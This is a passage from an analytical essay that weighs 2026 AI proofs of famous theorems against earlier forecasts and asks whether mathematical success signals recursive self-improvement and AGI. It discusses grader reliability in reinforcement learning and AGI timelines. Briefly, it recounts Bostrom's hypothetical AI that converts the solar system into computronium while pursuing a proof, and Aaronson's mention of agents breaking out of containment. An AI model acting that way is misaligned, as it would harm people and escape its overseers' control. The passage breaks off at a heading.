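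The condition that AI must be able to repeat its success looks easier to meet. OpenAI published hundreds of results on one day in October, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have added others. Jacob Tsimerman, a leading number theorist, said he would have accepted OpenAI's May result on distances between points in the plane into any journal "without hesitation". He has since announced that he is joining OpenAI. The distance problem was in geometry, though the solution used algebraic number theory.

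Because Litt had promised to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases, he would probably have had to pay by the end of 2026 even if he hadn't conceded. If the outcome counts as a "yes", Litt's implied probability of at most 25% gives him a log score of at least 2 bits (lower is better), while Besiroglu scores at most 2 bits. The Manifold price of 63% in April 2026 scores 0.67 bits, but those traders had another year of evidence, including Litt's statement that he expected to lose.

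### Tao on co-authors and the year 2050

In 2023 Terence Tao predicted that the AI of 2026 would be "a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research" if people used it properly and combined it with tools such as proof checkers, internet search and algebra software. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast website listed this among the few predictions that came true on schedule, but described it as AI becoming "a colleague in mathematics" by 2026 and left out both conditions.

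In September 2024, Tao compared OpenAI's o1 to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). It could reach a correct solution with many hints, but it made serious mistakes and didn't come up with the key ideas. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), an article on OpenAI's forum, reports that by March 2026 he considered current models "ready for primetime" in both fields.

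Tao's 2023 prediction was good. By the end of 2026, mathematicians had proved major theorems with AI, and Lean had checked the proofs. His condition about tools was important, because Lean is the main reason anyone can trust a proof of 17 million lines. AI is less convincing as a co-author in the writing itself. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped prepare a human-written version of OpenAI's result on distances, said that top models explain the easy parts at length and rush through the hard ones. Tao was too cautious in one respect, since OpenAI's agents worked out the Navier–Stokes proof without a mathematician as co-author in any ordinary sense.

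Tao seems to have been much further off on the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström writes that about a month before the proof, Tao suggested 2050. But Häggström links to another person's post on X, and it's unclear what kind of estimate 2050 was. If it was Tao's median, it was 15 years later than the Metaculus median. If he meant that he was 90% sure of a proof by 2050, with the same chance every year, his median would have been around 2034, slightly earlier than Metaculus's. He could also have been giving an example, or talking about a proof that people understand.

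*Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), a set of slides from the same month, makes it plausible that Tao gave a late estimate. The slides describe an "era of proof abundance" but maintain that most problems at the frontier of mathematics remain unsolved even after enormous spending on computing. A mathematician who believed both could easily have thought the most famous problem was decades from being solved. Earlier in the year, Tao had reportedly suggested that such problems might be solved through a collaboration between people and AI that nobody could yet imagine. This comes from gentic.news' *Terence Tao on AI and Mathematics*, which relayed a social media post, so the exact wording is again uncertain. If the report is accurate, he correctly predicted how the proof would happen but expected it far too late.

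### Hassabis, Szegedy and the founders of Harmonic

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium problem, and his remark influenced other forecasters, including the superforecaster Dan Mayland. Twenty months later OpenAI's AI solved one, while Google DeepMind had not announced a solution of its own by early December 2026. The remark was therefore a good guide to what AI in general would soon do but a poor guide to what Google DeepMind would do, even though Hassabis was talking about his own company.

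Scoring Hassabis's prediction requires deciding how soon "close" means and how confident he was. The prediction fails for every company if the deadline is 18 months, but succeeds for the field as a whole if it is two years. Because the outcome is already known, anyone who chose a deadline now would be choosing the score. Litt and Besiroglu could also disagree about whether a paper was good enough, but they had agreed on the date, the odds and the judge beforehand.

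Christian Szegedy, a pioneer of AI for mathematics, originally aimed for a superhuman AI mathematician by about 2029 and later brought the date forward to 2026. The revised date was exactly right if "superhuman" means solving problems that had defeated every human mathematician, but too early if it means being better than people at all the work mathematicians do. Litt says the models still lack many human skills, and the organisers of OpenAI's August meeting also spoke of "robustly superhuman" mathematics as something still to come. Under either definition, Szegedy's revised date was more useful than Litt's forecast of a couple of decades.

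Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, the founders of Harmonic, guessed dates for several milestones in one podcast conversation, so it is possible to compare their accuracy across questions. The transcript in *An AI human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem* garbles Navier–Stokes as "Not via Stokes", but the guesses are clear enough:

| Milestone | Guess | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
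| Winning the olympiad | 2025, "maybe 2024" | July 2025 |
| Navier–Stokes | "Might be 2026" | September 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis | "Maybe 2029" | November 2026 |

They were right about Navier–Stokes, and also about the olympiad if one takes the first of their two dates. Their forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was three years too late. They had treated Navier–Stokes as an easy Millennium problem and expected a long gap before the Riemann hypothesis, but the gap was ten weeks. This is an easy mistake to make, because a person can understand AI progress well and still misjudge which problems will suit AI.

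These optimists did well on mathematics, but optimistic predictions about AI in general have not been reliable. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on a forum, found that the predictions it evaluated about 2025 mostly overestimated progress. Its author warns of a selection effect, since people who make striking short-term predictions usually expect AI to impress. The opposite selection happens after a success, when people look for sceptics who said it would take decades.

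### Marcus on the Riemann hypothesis

Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about language models, accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an ambition for AI. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis 26 months later, so the ambition was more realistic than Marcus's criticism implied. But an accusation of hype isn't a forecast. OpenAI's 2024 models were nowhere near a proof, and someone could believe this without expecting slow progress over the next two years.

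Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, points to a different statement from 2024, in which he says he predicted that methods whose output can be formally verified would help mathematics more than other fields. Tao, in his slides, gives much the same explanation for the progress since then: proofs are objectively checkable and need no physical experiments, and there is a large literature to train on. Marcus therefore identified something important, but his prediction didn't specify how much mathematics would benefit. It would also have come true if AI had solved a few minor Erdős problems and made no progress elsewhere, so he deserves little credit for foreseeing the results of 2026.

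In November 2026 Marcus called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that current AI could not have found it alone. He also said that, as far as he had heard, it introduced no new techniques. Alpöge says he chose the direction, which partly supports Marcus's claim that the AI needed help. But he also credits Claude with a new substitute for the repeated zeros in Stepanov's method, which is evidence that the proof did introduce a new technique.

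## Whether success in mathematics predicts success in other work

Someone who forecast the mathematics results correctly may still be wrong about AGI, because mathematics may be a special case. People who think it isn't usually have one other kind of work in mind, research on AI itself. An AI that was good at this could speed up its own development, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and might then master other work much sooner. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

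1. AI now does the hardest mathematics.
2. The methods that achieved this are general, so they also work outside mathematics.
3. AI research is similar enough to mathematics for those methods to work there.
4. Therefore AI can soon speed up its own development.

Doubts about the premises compound. Someone who is 95% sure that AI does the hardest mathematics, 70% sure that the methods are then general, and 60% sure that they then extend to AI research should give all three together a probability of about 40%. AI could still speed up its own development for reasons unrelated to mathematics, so the remaining 60% isn't the probability that the conclusion is false.

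### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a short version of this argument in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, written soon after Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yudkowsky called the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named in advance, over three decades, as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He thought the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and that this unfortunately includes making AI better at making AI.

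Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%. Weapons need about 90%, but the early stages of enrichment take the most effort, so a company at 15% has already done over four fifths of the work. Engineers know that the same kind of machine can do the rest. Nobody knows whether the same is true of AI, so the comparison explains why he is afraid but isn't evidence that he is right.

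It matters whether people really named the problem in advance. AI companies have tried many of the hundreds of famous open problems, so anyone can pick an impressive success afterwards and call it a milestone. Yudkowsky accepts that before November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. A problem that people had chosen years earlier would avoid this objection.

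The examples that commentators gave in the days after the proof are less impressive than his claim:

- Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who later helped check the proof, said in 2024 that an AI able to prove the hypothesis was "not one I'd want to meet". He added that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. This is a clear case.
- Nick Bostrom used the hypothesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Williams describes it, an AI asked for a proof turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. Bostrom's story is about an AI causing a disaster while pursuing a harmless-looking goal. It doesn't treat a proof as a sign that such an AI is near.
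- The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2019 about what a language model might do with near-infinite data and computing power. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström remembered this as another example, but found on rereading that Alexander's problem was P versus NP.

There may well be more examples in thirty years of talks and online discussions, many of which included Yudkowsky. But Häggström's mistake shows how easily people can misremember a prediction as being about whatever later happened. It also suggests that a proof about P versus NP would have served just as well as the warning sign. Suppose AI had an independent 20% chance of solving each of the two problems because that problem happened to suit AI. The chance that at least one would seem to confirm the warning would then be 36%.

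A common reply to the warning is that a problem solved sooner than expected may just have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, accepted this, but said that finding radically more efficient AI algorithms might then be "easier than expected" too. His answer is partly right, since mathematicians judged the hypothesis hard largely because people had failed to prove it for so long, and researchers judge the difficulty of improving AI in much the same way. But this shows only that such judgements are unreliable, and researchers may instead be underestimating the difficulty. Mathematicians were also nearly certain that the hypothesis was true. Children learn to speak from far fewer words than a large language model needs, which is some reason to think that much better learning algorithms exist, but not that anyone will find them soon.

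The reply that the problem was easier than expected is more plausible for one theorem than for several. AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture and VP ≠ VNP that autumn, and it would be odd if all these problems had been easy. The simpler explanation is that AI had become much better at mathematics.

### Which parts of mathematics AI can do

If "the hardest mathematics" means proving statements that the best mathematicians couldn't prove, the first premise is nearly beyond dispute. The remaining doubts are about how much people helped and mathematical work other than proof.

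Marcus argues that the Riemann proof doesn't mean AGI has arrived, because AGI wouldn't have needed a mathematician to guide the whole process. He is right, but the need for guidance is a weaker objection to the argument about self-improvement, because AI companies employ many experts who can guide a model through AI research as Alpöge guided Claude through number theory. If such a partnership can do in six weeks what mathematicians couldn't do in 167 years, a similar one might speed up AI research long before any AI can work alone.

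In an Epoch AI podcast interview recorded before the major results of 2026, Daniel Litt listed things he had not yet seen from AI, including an interesting new definition, a good research question, a conjecture about some new phenomenon, the beginnings of a theory, and a new technique. The construction in the Unique Games proof and Claude's chain of theta lifts probably now count as new techniques. The other items remain open, because the major results were proofs of, or counterexamples to, statements that people had already formulated.

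Litt also said that AI's abilities were uneven within mathematics. Models were good at inequalities and optimization, where writing code helps and training data is probably easy to generate. In number theory and algebraic geometry they were "just not that good". When he asked for a proof in algebraic geometry, a model would mostly look for something close in the literature and add one or two steps of reasoning. He predicted that AI would not autonomously solve any Millennium problem in the next ten years.

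OpenAI's agents solved Navier–Stokes within a year of that interview, with some direction from staff, and the most famous problem in number theory was also solved two months later. Lists of what AI can't do are therefore a poor guide to its limits a year later, which should worry people who rely on such lists outside mathematics. Litt partly anticipated this when he warned against drawing strong conclusions from which problems the models could solve, since there were only three or four good models to observe.

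Litt's reasons also show why AI's success in mathematics might mean less than it seems. He thought the main obstacle to automating research, as to automating anything else, was that no model could do a task that takes a person six months. He expected that models might produce high-quality mathematical research once they could do software projects of that length. If that had been right, an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been strong evidence of general ability. But by August 2026 he had concluded that AI could write excellent papers without many of a mathematician's skills.

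IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess, a game people once thought required general intelligence to play well. Today's mathematical systems are much more general, since the same models write software and answer questions about almost anything. Chess is therefore an imperfect comparison, but it is still a reason to ask what made mathematics possible for AI and whether other work has the same feature.

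### How a proof checker trains a model

The usual answer is that a computer can check a proof but can't check most other work. This matters because of reinforcement learning, a method of training in which a model tries many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever succeeded. With Lean as the checker, a simple version works like this:

1. The model receives a theorem stated in Lean and writes, say, 16 different proofs.
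2. Lean checks them. Each proof that passes earns a reward of 1, and each proof that fails earns 0.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each result. If two proofs pass, the average is 0.125, so each success scores +0.875 and each failure scores −0.125.
4. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the successful proofs more likely and the failed ones less likely.
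5. The program repeats this with a huge number of theorems, choosing harder ones as the model improves.

In symbols, the adjustment to the parameters *θ* is proportional to:

Σ (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) ∇ log *P*(*y*ᵢ)

Here *y*ᵢ is the *i*th attempt, *r*ᵢ is its reward, *r̄* is the average reward, and *P*(*y*ᵢ) is the probability that the model writes that attempt. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises log *P* fastest. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on Lean proofs with a more elaborate method of the same general kind.

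If all 16 proofs fail or all 16 pass, every term is zero and the model learns nothing from that theorem. Training therefore needs problems the model can solve only some of the time. Mathematics has an almost unlimited supply of these, because anyone can make a hard theorem easier by adding assumptions or looking at a special case.

A grader's reliability matters most when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model gets 1% of its attempts right, and the grader accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the grader accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones. About 83% of the rewards then go to wrong answers, so the model mostly learns to write wrong answers that the grader accepts. Lean practically never accepts a false proof, so a model can learn from very rare successes.

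A checker also helps after training. If each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one. Lean can identify it automatically. The unreliable grader would also accept about 500 wrong answers, and someone would have to separate the correct one from them. Litt's remark that models could solve mildly interesting conjectures given a million attempts was about this kind of search, which is of little use without a way to tell which attempt succeeded.

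Most work lacks such a checker. A wedding planner waits months to find out whether a plan was good, hears conflicting opinions from guests, and can't repeat the same wedding 10,000 times. Williams thinks AI might come to solve the toughest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

### Work that a computer can't check

Yudkowsky's claim already allows for much of this objection, because he said only that the methods extend to things people can test. His critics often accept this. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI has improved rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but they see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether AI research is something people can definitely test.

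Häggström argues that mathematical ability has much in common with skill at AI research. He says the same of software engineering and cybersecurity, the other two fields in which he thinks AI has advanced enormously over the past year. He expects that within months AI will be capable of starting a spiral of self-improvement. But computers can check success in all three fields, by running a program's tests, detecting whether an attack got into a computer, or checking a proof in Lean. One would expect rapid progress in all three even if AI were improving only at work that computers can check, so the progress in software engineering and cybersecurity adds little evidence that the methods are general.

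Better evidence comes from OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model, which wrote its proofs in ordinary English. If Noam Brown is right that its training suited hard-to-verify tasks, training doesn't always require a perfect checker. A company can, for example, use another model to grade an answer against a list of requirements. Olympiad proofs are still a favourable case, because trained markers nearly always agree on whether a proof is correct but agree much less on whether a research question was worth asking.

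The gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks can grow even while AI improves at both. If a model's success rate rises from 40% to 90% on checkable tasks and from 10% to 30% on open-ended ones, the gap doubles from 30 to 60 percentage points, but the success rate on open-ended tasks triples. Anyone estimating how soon AI can do research should look at the success rate on open-ended tasks as well as the gap.

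Kapoor and colleagues have started to measure this directly. They point out that most tests of progress towards self-improvement use tasks with easily verifiable answers, which would overstate progress if open-ended work is harder. In their own project, CRUX, AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the agents' papers. This is the most relevant evidence on the sceptical side, since it concerns AI research and relies on human judgement. But these are only the project's first results, and Litt also thought AI's ideas about deep open problems in mathematics were nearly always nonsense not long before AI started solving such problems. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test regularly with better models.

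Other sciences provide a less direct comparison. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. AI therefore seems to be speeding up scientists' computer work more than their experiments.

### How much AI research resembles mathematics

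Some AI research is easy to check. Researchers can time a program to see whether it runs faster, or train a model and measure its errors to see whether it learns more from the same data. Williams notes that solving the Riemann hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimization that makes models more capable. The efficient algorithms that worry Soares are also easy to check, because anyone who finds one can show that it reaches a given score with less computation.

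Checking takes longer than in mathematics, though. If a Lean check takes ten minutes, one computer can run 4,320 of them in a 30-day month. If an experiment means training a small model for a day on the same computer, it can run only 30. Results also vary by chance between training runs, so a small improvement may need several runs to confirm. An idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, and a full-size test is very expensive.

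Other parts of the work have no obvious score, such as deciding which idea deserves a large experiment, judging whether a test measures the right thing, and interpreting a confusing result. Litt was sceptical of self-improvement because he was sceptical of claims that AI had sped up research in general. In mathematics, he thought AI had saved time on tasks such as finding a lemma in a paper, but that the bottleneck was having a good idea. He guessed that the models of the time raised productivity by no more than a percent or two. That estimate is now badly out of date for mathematics, but his distinction is still useful because speeding up one part of a job can leave the whole nearly as slow as before.

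A formula known as Amdahl's law gives the size of this effect. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose coding takes 30% of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster. The team then finishes its projects about 1.37 times faster, and even instant coding would raise this only to 1.43. If AI sped up 90% of the work tenfold, the team would finish about 5.3 times faster. A lab could therefore automate a lot of its work and see little overall change, then see a large change when AI takes over the remaining steps.

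### Google DeepMind's statements about its own research

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant "end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It also found that some components of that work were becoming automated, but that people remained involved.

The coding figures from the same report, given in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), fit this pattern. AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with roughly that level of AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet people still had to repeatedly guide or contribute to around 88% of changes.

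On 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had taken over as head of Google DeepMind in August, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that he also credited it with the faster pace of releases. Ten days earlier he had said on the lab's podcast that AI agents controlled part of the computing power for developing the next generations of Gemini and used it to run experiments. He also said the lab was still far from having AI develop successive generations without people.

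These statements are hard to reconcile fully. They may differ partly because Kavukcuoglu seems to use "recursive self-improvement" for any AI help in building the next model, which nobody doubts Google DeepMind has. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since the coding figures run only to September and he spoke two months later. But if AI's help were a major reason for faster gains, one would expect the October report to show some acceleration.

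The October finding is better evidence for now, because it comes from a formal assessment of whether AI was speeding up the lab's research as a whole. Google hasn't disclosed how much the agents' work contributed to recent models or what share of the computing they control. Four Gemini 4 releases in about five weeks prove little, since a company can release several versions of one generation quickly. Both sources may also be biased, since a company may want its safety report to be reassuring, and its chief may want to sound ambitious in an interview while competing with OpenAI and Anthropic.

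Even if the finding is correct, it should change people's views only moderately. Someone who expected mathematical ability to carry over quickly to other work might have given a 50% chance that a lab would still see no significant speed-up by the autumn of 2026, while a sceptic might have given 95%. With those numbers, the finding favours the sceptic by a factor of 1.9, slightly less than the factor of two that Yudkowsky gained on Christiano from the olympiad gold medal. The finding also came before the Riemann proof, so it barely tests Häggström's claim about the months after the proof.

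### Observations that would favour each side

Further AI proofs of famous theorems would do little to settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky expects AI to keep getting better at things a computer can check, and so do Kapoor and colleagues, so neither view would lose much credibility if AI proved the Hodge conjecture next year. The two views differ more on the following measurements.

| What to measure | If the ability carries over to AI research | If it doesn't |
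|---|---|---|
| Expert reviews of AI-written research papers, with the authorship hidden | Reviewers accept them about as often as good human papers | Reviewers keep rejecting them |
| A lab's progress for a given amount of computing and staff | It rises well above the earlier trend | It stays on the trend, even if AI writes nearly all the code |
| Code changes that need repeated human guidance | The share falls far below 88% and progress speeds up | The share stays high, or falls without speeding up progress |
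| AI-designed training methods that work in small models | Most still work in the largest models | Most gains disappear in larger models |

Progress for a given amount of computing is the most important of these measurements, but it is hard for outsiders to measure. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that much extra computing would produce better models even if AI contributed nothing to the research. A faster release schedule or a higher top score could therefore just reflect the spending. To separate the two, a lab would have to report how much computing and staff time each new model took, and compare models that reached the same score.

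Häggström said "within months", so his version of the argument will have failed if the leading labs still find no acceleration at the end of 2027. Someone who thinks mathematical ability will carry over to AI research within ten years could accept the same result without changing their mind much. Kapoor and colleagues haven't said that AI will never do open-ended research, so a single accepted paper wouldn't refute them, but regular acceptances would show that the chasm was closing.

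## How far the results should move AGI forecasts, and how far they have

Someone who is unsure how AI is progressing usually considers several possible views. A mathematics result should change their AGI date only if it was more likely under some of those views than under others. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, which can be compared with how much forecasters changed their dates after July 2025.

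### Three views and one proof

Suppose someone is undecided between three views of AI. On the broad view, AI is improving fast at nearly all kinds of work. On the checkable-only view, it is improving fast only where a computer can test the answer. On the slow view, it is improving slowly everywhere. This person then learns that AI has proved a famous theorem. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each view by the chance that view gave to the proof, and divides by the total. The numbers here are only illustrative:

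| View | Probability before | Chance of the proof | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 30% | 20% | 0.060 | 48% |
| Checkable-only | 20% | 20% | 0.040 | 32% |
| Slow | 50% | 5% | 0.025 | 20% |

The probability of the slow view falls from a half to a fifth. But the broad view remains 1.5 times as likely as the checkable-only view, because the proof was equally likely under both. The proof is therefore good evidence that AI is improving fast at something, but it doesn't show whether the improvement extends to work that computers can't check.

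Forecasting AGI also requires estimating the chance of AGI on each view. If the chance of AGI within ten years is 70% on the broad view, 20% on the checkable-only view and 5% on the slow view, the proof raises the overall chance from about 28% to 41%. This happens to be close to Christiano's 2022 statement that an olympiad gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. More theorems can't add much, because even ruling out the slow view completely would raise the overall chance to only 50%.

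Mathematics could still have a larger effect if the method used favours the broad view. The 2025 gold medallists were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary English, which no program could check. If that method had a 15% chance under the broad view and a 5% chance under the checkable-only view, the broad view would go from 1.5 times as likely as the other to 4.5 times as likely. Epoch AI similarly noted of the medal that in many other fields people can recognise good work but programs can't.

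Success in checkable work may also bring AGI closer by speeding up AI research. A forecaster who accepts this should assign AGI a higher probability under the checkable-only view. Raising that probability from 20% to 40% increases the overall probability after the proof from 41% to 47%.

### Why a second proof adds less

If AI proves another famous theorem, the calculation can be repeated with the same chances only if the two proofs are independent under each view. The slow view would then fall from 20% to about 6%. But the proofs are rarely independent, because the same models and training methods tend to be behind both.

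Anyone who still holds the slow view after the first proof must have some explanation for that proof, perhaps that famous theorems suit AI better than people thought. That explanation makes a second proof likely too. If a second proof now has a 50% chance under the slow view and an 80% chance under the other views, it lowers the probability of the slow view only to about 14%. It counts against the slow view by a factor of 1.6, compared with 4 for the first proof.

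At a dinner the night before he heard about the Riemann proof, Aaronson was asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, since AI had already proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He had learned a lot from that October result, so he had less to learn from the full proof.

How much a person should update therefore depends on what they already knew. Epoch AI thought the 2025 gold medal should certainly change the mind of anyone who hadn't realised that AI could solve easy and medium contest problems. For people who had followed the field, it was a small step. No model did well on the USA Mathematical Olympiad that March, but Epoch AI judged even then that o3-mini, a small public model, had much of the ability needed to do so.

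Forecasts can also change in anticipation of a result. In the week of the Riemann proof, the price of a contract on someone resolving P versus NP before 2028 rose from about 5% to over 50%. That reduced the surprise of a solution from about 4.3 bits to less than one bit. If AI solves the problem, traders who accepted the new price will already have made most of the change to their forecasts.

### Choosing the test after the result

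The calculation also assumes that somebody named the theorem in advance. Suppose instead that AI companies try 20 famous problems and commentators discuss whichever one falls. If the slow view gives each problem an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Under the other two views, each problem has a 20% chance of being solved, so at least one success is 99% likely. Seeing at least one success then favors those views over the slow view by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 4, and the slow view's probability falls from 50% to 39% rather than to 20%.

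Counting the failures as well corrects this. If AI solves exactly four of the 20 problems, that matches the number expected under the faster views, compared with one under the slow view. The likelihood ratio is then about 16, so a complete list of successes and failures can be much stronger evidence than a single success. Dependence between the problems would reduce this ratio, for the same reason that a second proof adds less evidence than the first.

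The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has graded a list of this kind. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described AI automating its own development during 2027 and included many measurable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measured quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, and by July more data had raised the estimate to about 75%. Although the list was fixed in advance, the estimate still depended on how the predictions were combined. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the median individual prediction was at 84%.

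People can also make the opposite mistake of replacing the test each time AI passes it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, written a week after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago he and many others would have said a dangerous AI would not appear without warning. Signs would come first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment or solving the Clay Institute's Millennium problems, and that would be the time to panic. He complains that people now respond to each sign by saying nobody ever doubted it, and then pick a new one.

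His memory of what people would have said is weaker evidence than a dated forecast, because people looking back remember the signs that came true. But his complaint is fair, since anyone who calls a result unsurprising should be able to point to an earlier forecast that gave it a high probability, and few people can. The median LEAP expert gave AI a 20% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2030, although the Clay Institute's rules explain some of that caution.

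### AGI dates from the LEAP panel

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI. By then AI had won olympiad gold and solved some Erdős problems, but full marks at the olympiad and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs were still to come.

The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with professionals' performance in 2025, and the system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is demanding enough that an AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still not qualify if it were a poor lawyer or cost a hundred times as much as a human one.

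The panel's experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that AGI, by this definition, would exist before 2100. If it did, the median year they expected it was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

Experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, assuming it arrives this century. Multiplying these by the 80% chance that it does gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, rather than 2050, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is approximate because the 80% and the dates are median answers to separate questions, and those medians may come from different people.

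#### What the panel was predicting

LEAP asked its panelists when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to agree should answer 2045. The institute plans to run the panel only until 2028, so most answers are about a vote that may never take place.

LEAP's 2025 question about slow and rapid progress was also about a future vote of the panel. The institute had to correct its report because it had presented expected vote shares as probabilities.

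The 2026 question avoids this problem because respondents give the probability of a majority rather than the size of the vote. However, these probabilities are about what a group of experts will agree to.

#### Superforecasters and the rise since 2025

Superforecasters have usually expected slower AI progress than experts, so their earlier date here is unusual. The three-year gap is small, given that the middle half of the experts' forecast covers 26 years, but superforecasters also gave an earlier date on a question about coding. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures an AI's "time horizon", the length of software task it completes at a given success rate, measured in hours of work by a human expert. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour tasks by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

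The same survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will matter by 2040. The question uses a ten-point scale that puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade") and electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century"). Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer.

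The first survey ran from June to August 2025, so the olympiad gold came in the middle of it. The later rise followed nine months of progress in mathematics, coding and many other areas. The institute does not attribute the rise to mathematics, so the survey results are evidence only that expectations went up during that period.

### Forecasts that changed because of coding

Some forecasters publish their reasons whenever they change their AGI dates. The first major revision after the olympiad gold moved the forecast later.

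In August 2025, a month after the contest, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* why he now expected AGI later. None of his reasons was about mathematics. He lowered his probability that AI could do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He had thought that much more training might suddenly make AI much better at software work during 2025. Instead, time horizons had doubled about every 135 days, which was faster than before but not a sudden jump. Models would need to double their horizons every 96 days to succeed on 80% of month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and he put the chance of that at about 25%.

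By spring 2026, forecasters were moving their dates earlier, again because of software. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had predicted in January that the longest time horizon at 50% success would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, Cotra (2026) called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though METR's range for that model was 5 to 66 hours.

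In April the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates earlier for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group's reasons included longer time horizons, a shorter doubling time and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6. It also mentioned the revenue of Anthropic's coding agent.

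Greenblatt changed direction the same month. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives about a 26% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and 30% for a weaker milestone. He had seen AI complete software projects that would take people months or years when success was easy and cheap to check. He had expected time horizons on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's usual tasks, but they seemed to be about 20 times as long.

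This evidence resembles the mathematics results because the AI could test its own answers. Greenblatt thinks it did so well because it can write a set of tests and keep correcting its work until they pass. He still moved his dates, partly because such work might speed up AI research even if AI improves less at everything else. He expects only a moderate effect, since most AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgement. In his own trial, AI did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects, but only a few days to just over a week of work on an AI research problem, where it had few good ideas.

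In August 2026, a month after AI scored full marks at the olympiad, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, said their dates hadn't changed much. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was now November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. One of their methods makes it clear why a perfect olympiad score had no effect. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. He assumed that the speed-up minus one, which was 1 at the time and would have to reach 19, doubles every five months:

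log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. The method has no place for a mathematics result, unless someone thinks the result changes how fast coding will improve.

### METR's report on Anthropic

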